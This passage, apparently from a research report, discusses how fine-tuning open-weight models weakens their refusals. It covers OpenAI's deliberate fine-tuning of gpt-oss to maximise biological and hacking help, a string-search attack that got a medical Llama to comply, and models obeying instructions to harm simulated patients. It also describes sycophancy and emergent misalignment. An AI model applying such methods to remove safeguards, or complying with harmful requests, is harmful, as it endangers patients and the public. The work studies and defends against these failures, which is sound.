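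The extra training clearly raised gpt-oss's scores in biology, both because the model stopped refusing and because it became more capable. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. It was generally the strongest open-weight model, though often by a small margin. In separate tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The extra training did not clearly improve the model's hacking. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the attacks on simulated networks without hints, mostly because of general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up on promising approaches too soon.

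Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release would add at most a little to the biological capabilities available to attackers. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish. Outside reviewers, including SecureBio and the AI-evaluation non-profit METR, had made 22 recommendations on an early draft. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 marked most urgent. For example, it added a test of laboratory troubleshooting with questions the model could not have seen in training.

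The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstates the risk that gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues gave only gpt-oss the extra training and so underestimated what an attacker could do with the other three. The absolute result can understate the risk, because the most dangerous version that a team manages to produce may be considerably less dangerous than the worst possible one. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training dataset was fairly small, that they gave the models only simple tools, and that an attacker might gain more by restoring the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says it is still unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

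Wallace and colleagues acknowledge another weakness of relying on marginal risk, which is that small increases add up. If each new open-weight model scores 3 points above the best existing one, and every developer judges that increase negligible, the best score will have risen by 30 points after ten releases, even though no single release looked dangerous. The hacking results also quickly became outdated. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its hosted model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers and had written working attacks without human guidance (Thinking Machines Lab, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, 2026).

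### What later releases have done

As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported a study like OpenAI's. OpenAI did not repeat the study for gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that check text against a written policy. According to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, the company fine-tuned them from gpt-oss without adding biological or cybersecurity data, so it decided that the earlier worst-case result still applied. Reusing the result was reasonable because an attacker could already download gpt-oss, and the new models had not learned anything more about weapons. The same argument would not show that the new models still refused the same requests, because fine-tuning can change refusals without adding dangerous knowledge.

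Thinking Machines Lab did run a worst-case fine-tuning study before it released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters, in July 2026. It also ran its own tests and gave four outside organisations early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, FAR.AI for help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for deception and sabotage. Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including people with eating disorders, which shows that a developer can test for at least some of the failures that would matter to the clinics. Thinking Machines Lab concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, which is again a judgement about marginal risk.

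*Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), dated 5 November, describes a staged release of Thinking Machines Lab's next model. The company first offered the model through its own fine-tuning service and intended to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety testing. Casper and colleagues recommend staged release because the developer can watch how people use a model, and what they try to turn it into, while it can still change its plans. One week may be enough to catch an obvious failure, but it is hardly enough to see what a medical company builds from the model.

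### Why a worst case does not cover the clinics

A developer might reply that the worst-case study already covers the clinics. Training on patient messages is one of the many things people could do to the model, and a poor choice for anyone who wants to cause harm, so its effects should be no worse than the limit found in that study.

For deliberate misuse this is correct, provided that the study came close to the true worst case. If an expert team with a large budget cannot turn the model into a competent guide to making a nerve agent, then the medical-software firm will not do so by accident. The firm and the clinics can rely on that result without hiring chemists, which is a real saving. In symbols, let $M(t)$ be the help that the model gives an attacker after some fine-tuning $t$. Then

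$$M(t_{\text{firm}}) \le \max_t M(t)$$

But the clinics also need to know the harm to patients, $P(t_{\text{firm}})$, which the formula does not limit. A model can become worse at advising patients while its knowledge of weapons stays the same.

The more dangerous model can differ between the two kinds of harm. Wallace and colleagues concentrated on gpt-oss-120b because it was more capable than gpt-oss-20b, which is sensible when the danger is a skilled attacker. A clinic might prefer gpt-oss-20b because it runs on a machine with only 16 gigabytes of memory, but in that setting the smaller model is more dangerous because it is less accurate. On HealthBench, a test based on realistic health conversations, OpenAI reports a score of 57.6 per cent for the larger model and 42.5 per cent for the smaller. On a set of short factual questions, without access to the internet, the larger model gave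 a wrong answer 78 per cent of the time and the smaller one 91 per cent.

Even for refusals, where both the attacker and the firm change the same behaviour, the limit is too high to be useful. Wallace and colleagues brought the refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero, so the worst case is a harmful compliance rate of nearly 100 per cent. Suppose the clinics receive 100,000 messages a year and 100 of them contain a request that the assistant should refuse. If the reference model complies with 3 per cent of such requests, the clinics can expect 3 harmful replies. After the firm's fine-tuning the number might be 2 or 20, and all the firm can learn from the worst-case study is that it cannot exceed 100. In TamperBench, harmless fine-tuning raised the scores, but by much less than deliberate attacks did. One Llama 3 model averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after deliberate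 attacks. The firm needs to know the harmful compliance rate of its own version, which nobody can measure until the firm has trained that version.

The marginal-risk argument does not help the clinics either. An attacker who can't get help from gpt-oss may get it from another model, so OpenAI could reasonably discount help that DeepSeek's model already offered. But the teenager recovering from anorexia uses the assistant her clinic provides, and its bad advice harms her just as much even if other assistants would have given it too. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, accordingly lists the accidental loss of safeguards separately from misuse.

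The developer can still reduce accidental harm by testing the model's answers to ordinary medical questions, since an error in a widely used model can reappear in every product built on it. But its tests will always have gaps. Thinking Machines Lab tested Inkling on harmful requests in 17 languages, but a city clinic may have patients who speak a language that wasn't tested. gpt-oss-120b scored 86 per cent in Spanish but only 62 per cent in Yoruba on a general knowledge test, so a good result in one language is a poor guide to performance in another. The developer also cannot know what thousands of fine-tuners will put in their training data.

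Developers increasingly tell customers which uses need further testing or should be avoided. OpenAI states that the gpt-oss models are not intended for diagnosing or treating disease. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) tells deployers to run their own tests for their particular use, language and population, especially where vulnerable people are involved. It also advises against using Inkling in medicine without human oversight, validation for the specific field and additional fine-tuning. The advice to fine-tune is sound as far as medical knowledge goes, but a firm that follows it will be using a different model from the one whose refusals the developer tested.

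## How much fine-tuning changes a model's safety

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that a fine-tuner can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. They fine-tuned two safety-trained models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-Chat, and then gave them harmful requests. Training on a few harmful examples weakened refusals the most. But as the researchers explained in a policy brief for Stanford HAI, the models also refused less often after training on ordinary datasets with no harmful content. The medical-software firm therefore can't protect itself just by checking that its patient messages are harmless.

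Other researchers have since found the same effect in several families of open-weight models. Their estimates of its size differ enormously, and some fine-tuned models behave more safely than the originals. The size of the effect also depends on how researchers define "less safe".

### Weaker refusals, new capabilities and new errors

Fine-tuning can make a model more dangerous in three ways that are easy to confuse. The model may carry out requests that the reference model refused, even though it has gained no new knowledge. It may gain a capability that can be misused, as when training on pharmacology makes it more useful to nurses but also to poisoners. Or it may start making mistakes in the work it was fine-tuned for, such as giving wrong doses or treating some patients worse than others.

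Dombrowski and colleagues proposed multiplying a model's accuracy on hazardous questions ($A$) by its compliance with dangerous requests ($C$), which helps to separate refusals from capabilities. Suppose a model starts with $A = 0.4$ and $C = 0.1$, so the product is 0.04. If fine-tuning weakens its refusals and $C$ rises to 0.3, the product triples to 0.12. If fine-tuning instead teaches it more chemistry and $A$ rises to 0.6, the product rises only to 0.06. Neither number changes if the model gives a wrong dose to a patient who asks how many tablets to take, because the patient has not made a dangerous request.

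Because most researchers count refusals, the evidence on capabilities and errors is thinner.

### A hundred models

The broadest study is *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026), which covers 100 models. They include widely used medical and legal fine-tunes, as well as controlled fine-tunes of open-weight models, which Khan and colleagues examined alongside the originals. They used general safety benchmarks and benchmarks written for particular fields.

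Fine-tuning changed safety results substantially but in no consistent direction, and the same model often improved on some benchmarks and got worse on others. Suppose the medical-software firm's version complies with 2 per cent of requests for help with weapons, down from 4 per cent, but with 12 per cent of requests for dangerous prescriptions, up from 5 per cent. If the firm ran only one of these tests, its choice of test would determine whether the model appeared safer or more dangerous.

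Khan and colleagues conclude that testing the original model is not enough, and that someone has to test the fine-tuned version again in settings like those where people will use it. The result also counts against the claim that fine-tuning always makes models less safe. Some of the disagreement between benchmarks may come from unreliable scoring, which would be another reason not to trust a single score. The study's great strength is that it includes models that people actually use, whose makers had their own data and purposes.

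### The same training, applied to four models

For a more controlled comparison, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, fine-tuned four models on up to five kinds of harmless data. They used LoRA and went through the data once each time. They then measured how often each model refused harmful requests on seven benchmarks and compared the average with that of the reference model. If $R_b$ is the share of requests that a model refuses on benchmark $b$, the change is

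$$\Delta = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{b=1}^{7}\left(R_b^{\text{fine-tuned}} - R_b^{\text{reference}}\right)$$

A negative number means that the fine-tuned model refuses less. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Model | Average refusal rate before | Mathematics | Coding | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
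| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Refusal rates fell in 15 of the 16 cases and stayed the same in the other, with an average fall of about 23 percentage points. Fine-tuning on mathematics did little harm to any model's safety, while fine-tuning on general instructions harmed them all. The effect of coding data depended on the model, so a firm could not have predicted it from the type of data alone. Qwen3 barely changed, but the smaller Llama went from refusing 78.1 per cent of harmful requests to 13.6 per cent.

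The averages also hide disagreements between benchmarks, such as those Khan and colleagues found. After medical training, the larger Llama refused 79.5 per cent of the requests in HarmBench, a common benchmark of harmful requests, but only 22.1 per cent of those in another, AdvBench. If the firm had run only HarmBench, it might have concluded that the model still refused most harmful requests.

Seth and colleagues ran each combination once, so a difference of a few points may be chance. They also used a single training recipe, and longer training or other settings could give different results. Nearly all of their models got worse, while many in the larger study improved on at least some tests. One possible reason is that Seth and colleagues trained on task data alone, whereas the makers of published medical models may have added safety examples. Averaging seven benchmarks can also hide an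 improvement on one of them.

Seth and colleagues also fine-tuned the smaller Llama on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors, producing a model very close to the medical-software firm's. It took on a helpful medical manner, but its refusal rate fell from 87.0 to 57.5 per cent on HarmBench and from 96.0 to 81.5 per cent on AdvBench. It began to answer questions such as how to make illegal drugs. When the researchers asked how a nurse could take controlled drugs from a dispensing cabinet without leaving a record, it kept repeating a sentence about regulatory requirements, neither refusing nor helping.

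The model refused fewer requests but did not become more capable. Its score on MedMCQA, a test of medical exam questions, fell from 52.5 to 50.6 per cent. Seth and colleagues warn that a lower refusal rate is not evidence that a model has learned anything hazardous. The model can still be more dangerous, because the share of HarmBench requests it did not refuse rose from 13.0 to 42.5 per cent. If it complied with every request it did not refuse and its dangerous knowledge stayed the same, the product of its accuracy and compliance rate more than tripled.

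### A study that found little change

The losses are not always so large. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (2026), Paramkusham fine-tuned three models with 1.1 to 2.6 billion parameters on healthcare, legal and financial data. Paramkusham trained each version three times, with different random starting points, and also tried several protective methods and a deliberately misleading version of the data, for a total of 216 runs. The test was 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, put to the models directly.

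After ordinary fine-tuning, the harmful compliance rate of the safety-trained models rose by only 3.3 percentage points on average. The largest increase was 10.3 points, for the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2 after healthcare training. Misleading training data did not consistently make things worse.

Paramkusham's results may differ from the clinical assistant's because of the data. Paramkusham's healthcare set consisted of multiple-choice exam questions and questions about research papers, with short answers, while Seth and colleagues used conversations. The medical-software firm also has conversations, so the larger losses are probably more relevant to it. But Paramkusham's result has the advantage of repeated runs, and it shows that harmless medical training doesn't always destroy a small model's refusals.

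### Customers' personal data and other languages

Firms often fine-tune models on their own customer messages. Choudhari and Singh (2026) did this in *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, using 5,000 pairs of real messages from a booking service's customer support. They trained open models with up to 8 billion parameters on three versions of the data: one with personal data left in, one with it removed, and one with it left in but the speakers' roles swapped. They then tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model ought to refuse.

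On average, the models gave a strong refusal to 42.6 per cent of the requests before fine-tuning and to less than 10 per cent afterwards. Refusals fell most when the training messages included personal data, and those models also leaked such data in more than a tenth of their replies while giving harmful answers. Swapping the roles reduced the leaks somewhat but did not reliably restore the refusals.

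Choudhari and Singh found a large shift towards harmful compliance, but the fall in strong refusals does not measure the harmful compliance rate, because a weaker refusal is not necessarily a harmful answer. Even before fine-tuning, the models strongly refused fewer than half of the requests, so a booking company that chose one of them would already have had a safety problem.

They also asked the models philosophical questions. The fine-tuned versions often brought the conversation back to bookings, and the ones trained on personal data sometimes included customers' details in their answers. The same could happen with the medical-software firm's patient messages. Unlike a stored test result read out by the clinics' assistant, these details would come from the model's own parameters, so the firm could test for the problem before any clinic connects its records.

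The language of the messages also matters. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models on harmless data translated into nine languages, then tested them with harmful requests in several languages. In some combinations the harmful compliance rate rose fourfold, while in others the model refused too much. Training in a language other than English often changed the model's internal activity less than training in English did, but still pushed the model towards one of these extremes.

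A fourfold rise can mean an increase from 2 to 8 per cent or from 20 to 80 per cent, so a firm needs the actual rates for each language its patients use to judge how serious the rise is. Its other quality checks may not reveal a problem, because the changes in safety did not follow the models' scores for general ability.

### Medical models that people have already published

The clinics could also buy an existing medical model. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto compared 14 of these with their general counterparts. Each model controlled a simulated robot in a patient's room and received 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm, give a patient somebody else's medication, or show a patient's health records on the television. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response violated the American Medical Association's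 principles of medical ethics.

In 7 of the 14 pairs, the medical model committed fewer violations than its general counterpart. The average violation rate was 3.4 points lower for the medical models, a difference that could easily be chance ($p = 0.451$). But results varied by maker. UltraMedical's models were consistently safer than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. The 4-billion-parameter MedGemma was less safe than its counterpart, and the 27-billion-parameter version was safer.

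Clinics therefore learn little about a model's safety from the label "medical". These comparisons also can't separate the effect of medical data from the effect of any other training the maker added, but a clinic choosing a product mainly needs to know the combined effect.

A clinic choosing a medical model also needs to know how safe the original model was. Every Llama model that Nakao and Takemoto tested had a violation rate above 60 per cent, and many of the medical models are versions of Llama. A medical model could therefore be no worse than its original and still carry out most of the harmful instructions. A small average change can also be misleading, because a model that already obeys nearly every harmful instruction can't get much worse.

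Plain requests may also be too easy a test. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a published medical version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*. The model refused all 100 harmful requests when asked directly, but 31 per cent of attacks succeeded when the researchers used a program that searches for strings of characters likely to make a model comply. A firm would have to run the same attack on the reference model to find out how much of this weakness the medical training had caused.

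### Better at the job and worse in other ways

Fine-tuners usually check whether the model has improved at its new task, and when it has, they may overlook other changes. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. Its decision-quality score rose from 0.341 to 0.524, while its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only slightly, from 91.5 to 87.5 per cent. A bank would probably have been pleased with both results.

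They then tested it with prompts that pushed it towards unfair lending. The share of answers that used characteristics such as sex or religion to justify a decision rose from 66.7 to 95.8 per cent, and refusals fell from 8.3 per cent to none. These percentages would fit a test with only 24 prompts, in which biased answers would have risen from 16 to 23 and refusals fallen from 2 to 0. Those numbers are too small to support a precise estimate. The model was also badly biased before fine-tuning. Still, the general benchmark gave almost no sign of a problem that could lead the bank to break the law.

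Other researchers found similar trade-offs in *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026). Medical training raised scores on MedQA, another set of medical exam questions, but lowered them on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Training on programming tasks improved the model's Python but made its answers more stereotyped. In another experiment, however, fine-tuning improved the behaviour the researchers were trying to protect.

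Paramkusham also found that TruthfulQA scores changed in both directions. Gemma 2 lost between 5.6 and 6.9 points after healthcare or financial training, while a Llama model with 1.2 billion parameters gained about 2 points after legal or financial training. Checking only refusals would have missed part of the decline in Gemma's financial version.

None of this proves that a fine-tuned medical model will give more wrong doses. TruthfulQA consists of general questions, and a model can repeat fewer popular myths while making more mistakes about painkillers. A score on exam questions is closer to what the clinics need, but those questions are multiple-choice, unlike the ones patients ask. The firm has to look for errors in the kinds of answers its own model will give.

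Refusal counts are also too crude for many medical questions. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) introduces MedHarm, a set of 1,100 high-risk medical questions in ten categories that call for refusal, caution or safe redirection. General models, medical fine-tunes and separate safety filters failed on it in different ways, so the clinics could not assume that a general filter would correct a medical model's mistakes.

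Fine-tuning can also make a model more likely to tell users what they want to hear, a tendency called sycophancy. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Nghiem and colleagues found that long fine-tuning on harmless instructions weakened models' resistance to sycophancy. A sycophantic assistant might support a patient's plan to stop taking a medicine, and a test made up of requests for weapons and illegal drugs would not reveal this problem. Training on bad medical advice or insecure code can also make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

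### Image models that kept some of their safety

The strongest evidence that fine-tuning doesn't always remove a model's safety comes from text-to-image models. In *Open Models, Open Risks*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested more than 200 of them from Hugging Face with three kinds of attack. Many of the derivatives kept a meaningful degree of safety even without separate safeguards. Han and colleagues concluded that the loss of safety was "neither universal nor uniform".

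Han and colleagues also found that earlier measurements exaggerated the danger. A program that detects unsafe images may count an attack as successful even if the picture is garbled or no longer matches the request. They counted only unsafe pictures that were plausible and matched the request, and still found a group of high-risk models. Some openly offered sexual content, but others looked harmless until the researchers tested them.

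This large sample of models that people have chosen to publish is a useful check on experiments in which researchers do all the fine-tuning themselves. However, a model that keeps some safety may still have lost much of it. Image models also fail differently from language models, since the harm is in the picture rather than in instructions that someone could follow. The results are a good reason to reject the claim that derivatives are always unsafe, but the medical-software firm can't use them to predict how often its own model will refuse.

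### Small models and frontier models

Most of the experiments with language models used small ones. Paramkusham tested models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. Seth and colleagues, like Choudhari and Singh, tested models with at most about 8 billion, but Nakao and Takemoto included a medical model with 70 billion. The largest models on Thinking Machines Lab's fine-tuning service have about 125 times as many parameters as the largest one in Seth and colleagues' table.

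Small models are still worth studying because many firms use them. For example, a clinic that runs one on its own computer does not have to send patient messages elsewhere. The results apply most directly to firms that use small models.

It is less clear whether larger models lose less safety when fine-tuned. Results for the two sizes of MedGemma suggest that they might, but results for the two Llama models in Seth and colleagues' experiment were mixed. The larger Llama lost less than half as many points as the smaller one after training on code, but more after medical training. The two Llama models also come from different releases, so size may not explain either difference.

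There is much less evidence about frontier models, the most capable models of their time. *Illusory Safety* (2025), from FAR.AI, covers DeepSeek R1 and the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then allowed customers to fine-tune. But the researchers trained the models on harmful examples to break their safeguards, so the results do not show what ordinary fine-tuning would do.

Nakao and Takemoto found a median violation rate of 23.7 per cent for hosted models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compared with 72.8 per cent for open-weight models. That is a good reason to prefer some of the hosted models when they are used without fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that their refusals would survive fine-tuning. Because their violation rates start lower, fine-tuning could also raise them by more.

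The 2023 experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo still appears to be the closest test of ordinary customisation on a leading hosted model. OpenAI has since trained far more capable models and changed its safety training, so the result is a weak guide to how a current model would respond. Outsiders can't easily repeat the experiment because they depend on the developer to offer fine-tuning. A company that runs a fine-tuning service could repeat it by training its largest models on the same harmless datasets that Seth and colleagues used and publishing the refusal rates before and after.

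## Whether the effect of fine-tuning can be predicted or repaired without testing

If the medical-software firm could predict from its patient messages how much fine-tuning would weaken its model's refusals, or could reliably restore them afterwards, it could skip most re-testing. Researchers have tried both, and some methods can identify risky training examples or restore many lost refusals, but none can yet predict how a firm's own finished model will behave.

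### How harmless training can disturb refusals

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, the model's internal activity, and the last list determines which word comes next. Researchers comparing this activity on harmful and harmless requests find that much of the difference lies along one direction or a few. Refusals also depend on relatively few parameters. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which removing a particular 3 per cent of a model's parameters made its safety collapse, while removing a random 3 per cent had a negligible effect.

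Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters in many small steps. At each step, the training program measures the model's error on a few examples, calculates which way to move each parameter to reduce that error, and moves them all slightly. Unless the examples include refusals, nothing in this calculation protects the model's tendency to refuse.

Refusal rates fell by an average of about 23 percentage points in the experiments by Seth and colleagues, although a simple geometric argument suggests that the damage should be tiny. If each parameter is one dimension of a space, a model with 8 billion parameters is a point in that space, and a training step moves it a short distance. If refusals depend on 1,000 directions and the step is in a random direction, only about one part in 8 million of the step's squared length would lie along those 1,000. On this assumption, a training step for a harmless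 task would be almost at right angles to all the directions that matter for safety.

### The geometric account

Springer and colleagues' explanation is that training follows a curved path. An invented model with two parameters shows how this works. Let $x$ affect the new task and $y$ affect refusals, and let the error on the new task be

$$E = -x - cxy$$

where $c$ is a small positive number. Training starts at $x = 0$ and $y = 0$. At that point, raising $x$ reduces the error and changing $y$ makes no difference, so the first step is exactly at right angles to the refusal direction. But as soon as $x$ is above zero, raising $y$ also reduces the error, and training begins to push $y$ as well. After a short time $t$, $x$ has grown to about $t$ and $y$ to about $ct^2/2$.

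The harm to refusals grows roughly with the square of $y$, so it grows with the fourth power of time. Springer and colleagues prove a general version for early training:

$$\text{loss of safety} \ge k\,\lambda\,\gamma^2\,t^4$$

Here $k$ is a constant, $\lambda$ measures how sharply safety falls when the parameters move in a sensitive direction, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the path bends towards such directions. If training lasts twice as long, this minimum loss is 16 times as large, so a smooth process can look like a sudden collapse.

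The formula measures the loss by how much less probable the proper replies become, not by the rate of harmful compliance. It also assumes that the path bends towards the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues confirmed that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, but they did not measure $\gamma$ because the calculation still takes too much compute, so a firm cannot yet use the formula with its own numbers.

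The account does explain why starting at right angles to the safety-related directions isn't enough. In the two-parameter model, a firm that checked only the first step would find nothing wrong. Removing the $y$ part of every step would keep $y$ at zero, but in a real model the sensitive directions turn as the parameters change, so steps that avoid the directions measured before training can run into the new ones. Springer and colleagues conclude that a defence has to keep updating its estimate of these directions. Their theorem covers training that makes no attempt to avoid them, so it does not show how quickly a fixed estimate would fail.

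### Safety routing and parameter drift

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, looked for where in the model refusals fail. They fine-tuned every parameter of Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion) on 100 harmless examples. The Llama model's harmful compliance rate on one benchmark rose from 6 to 75 per cent. In a version with extra safety training, they measured how strongly each layer's activity favoured the opening words of a refusal over those of a helpful answer. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusing still grew through the middle and late layers, but the signal for answering grew earlier and ended up stronger. They call this a failure of "routing", meaning that the model still registers that the request is dangerous, but this no longer leads to a refusal.

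In one test of this idea, they copied the activity after the final layer from the safer model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9 per cent of the preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the final activity almost completely determines the next word, so copying it would restore the refusal wherever the damage had occurred. It is more telling that, after the 100 harmless examples, training on only 10 safety examples reduced the harmful compliance rate to zero.

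The original damage came from heavy training, which also lowered the Llama model's score on a general knowledge test by almost 14 points. With LoRA, the rate was only 2.4 per cent after 100 examples but 44.8 per cent after 5,000. LoRA alone therefore does not protect a firm that fine-tunes on a large set of patient messages.

In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked how a model's parameters changed during fine-tuning. They trained one copy of the model on harmful examples and another to prefer safe answers, then used the differences between these copies and the original to define a "danger" direction and a "safety" direction. In all three models they tested, fine-tuning the original on harmless data moved its parameters steadily in the danger direction and hardly at all in the safety direction.

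In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 during the early, rapid phase when most of the drift occurred, then dropped below 1 even though the drift had slowed. A firm that tests its model halfway through training could therefore get a reassuring result just before the model largely stops refusing harmful requests.

The three accounts are compatible, because parameters could follow a curved path in a harmful direction and thereby disrupt the late layers that turn detected danger into a refusal. But the accounts suggest different remedies. If some examples push the parameters further in the harmful direction than others, a firm could remove those examples before training. If the model still detects danger after fine-tuning, a small repair might be enough.

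### Scoring the training examples

Wang and colleagues turned their account into a risk score called SQSD. For each training example $z$, they calculate the step $u_m$ that the example would cause in each of the model's matrices $m$. They then compare that step with the danger direction $D_m$ and the safety direction $S_m$:

$$\text{risk}(z) = \sum_m \left[\cos(u_m, D_m) - \cos(u_m, S_m)\right]$$

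The cosine is 1 when two arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. An example gets a high score if it pushes the model towards the harmful copy and away from the safe one.

To test the score, they ranked harmless examples from two public instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, and split them into five groups of 1,000. They then fine-tuned a separate model on each group. The table gives some of the resulting harmful compliance rates. For the last two rows, they calculated the scores on one model and used them to choose data for another.

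| Model fine-tuned | Highest-risk group | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters (Dolly) | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion (Dolly) | 79.8% | 57.3% | 37.5% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion (Dolly) | 45.3% | 14.7% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion, with scores from the 8-billion version | 28.9% | 9.8% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 2.0% |
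| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, with scores from Qwen3 | 79.6% | 71.1% | 33.6% | 28.4% | 28.0% |

The score predicted the order of the rates correctly in 10 of 12 settings, far more than the rival scores did. Examples from the same harmless dataset can evidently produce either a fairly safe model or a very unsafe one. But the score predicts only the order of the rates. The lowest-risk group had a rate of 2.6 per cent in one case and 28 per cent in another, a difference that would matter a great deal to a clinic. The score also worked much less well when Wang and colleagues calculated it from a starting point where the model was insensitive to the two directions.

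A simpler method would be to count how many training examples the reference model refuses. A firm's data might include harmless questions about overdoses that clinic staff answered but the model tends to refuse, and training on these teaches the model to answer them. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that such training can also make a model answer harmful requests, but that the initial refusal rate is a poor guide to how many. Across nine versions of a harmless dataset, the rank correlation between that rate and later harm in a Llama 3.1 model was only 0.10, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The reference model initially refused 94 per cent of one version and 91 per cent of another. After training, the model trained on the first version did not refuse 5 per cent of harmful requests, while the model trained on the second did not refuse 69 per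 cent. The researchers attribute the gap to whether a model can fit the examples by learning a superficial pattern, without becoming less inclined to refuse in general. They trained on each version only once, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

Other scores measure whether an example pushes the parameters in a direction that conflicts with safety. Guo and colleagues used two published scores to pick the 100 examples with the least conflict. Llama models trained on these examples still complied with 53 to 67 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 76 per cent after training on random examples. In a version with extra safety training, examples picked using one of the scores did more damage than random ones.

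*SAFE-DRIFT* takes a different approach and selects data under a limit on unwanted change. The fine-tuner supplies prompts on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. The method estimates how much a change $\Delta\theta$ in the parameters would alter the answers to those prompts, then looks for the most useful training data that keeps the estimate within a budget $\rho$:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta \le \rho$$

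The matrix $F$ measures how sensitive the answers are to movement in each direction. In experiments with OLMo 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, the predicted change had a rank correlation with the actual change of 0.967 after medical training and 0.670 after training on emotional-support conversations. The medical model lost 3.8 points on TruthfulQA, compared with 6.9 points when the researchers chose data at random, but it also gained less on medical exam questions (1.5 points instead of 3.3).

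These are good predictions of how much the model will change, but the change can be an improvement. With the emotional-support data, a looser budget tended to go with better results on the protected tests. The four main experiments protected scores for bias, truthfulness, mathematics and general knowledge, but not refusals. A firm could use harmful requests as its reference prompts, but it would need evidence that the method works for them. The researchers also warn that the method can underestimate drift in any behaviour the prompts do not cover.

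### Inspecting the finished parameters

Some measures require the fine-tuned model, so they could at best replace the safety test. Springer and colleagues calculated how far the changes in a model's parameters overlapped with its safety-sensitive directions, using a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, each fine-tuned on seven datasets. The overlap mostly separated the dangerous datasets from the benign ones when they changed all the parameters, but there was no clear relationship when they used LoRA.

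The effect of the same data again depended on the model. LoRA training on 100 mathematics problems raised the Qwen model's harmfulness score from 1.24 to 3.63 on a scale from 1 to 5, but left the Llama model's at about 1.1.

*Safety Direction Adapter* compared the refusal direction in fine-tuned models with the one in their originals. Across 20 models, the similarity between the two directions was only weakly related to how much less safe the model had become. Sushi-Coder, a coding version of Qwen3, had almost the same refusal direction as its original but scored 13.5 points lower on safety.

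### A patch for a whole family of models

The same researchers set out to repair models that people had already published. They used keywords to narrow the roughly 2,700 derivatives they had counted on Hugging Face to about 1,300. They then used a language model to check whether each description covered the model's task, training method, data and safety. They read the best descriptions and chose a varied set of models. Their sample therefore favours well-documented models and cannot be used to estimate how common safety loss is on the site.

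Their main study tested 14 small models from two families, including the originals, on 15 benchmarks. On average, the Llama derivatives scored 4.9 points lower on safety than the original, or about 3.1 points lower excluding a base model that had never received the original's post-training. The Qwen derivatives were slightly safer on average, but their score for answering harmless requests was 20 points lower. The models' descriptions did not reliably indicate these results. For example, one Llama derivative made to remove refusals lost only 1.9 points on safety, much less than Sushi-Coder.

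To make the patch, the researchers average the original model's internal activity on harmful prompts and subtract its average on harmless ones. This gives a safety direction $v$. They then change selected matrices $W$ in the derivative:

$$W' = W + \lambda\,v\,(v^{\top}W)$$

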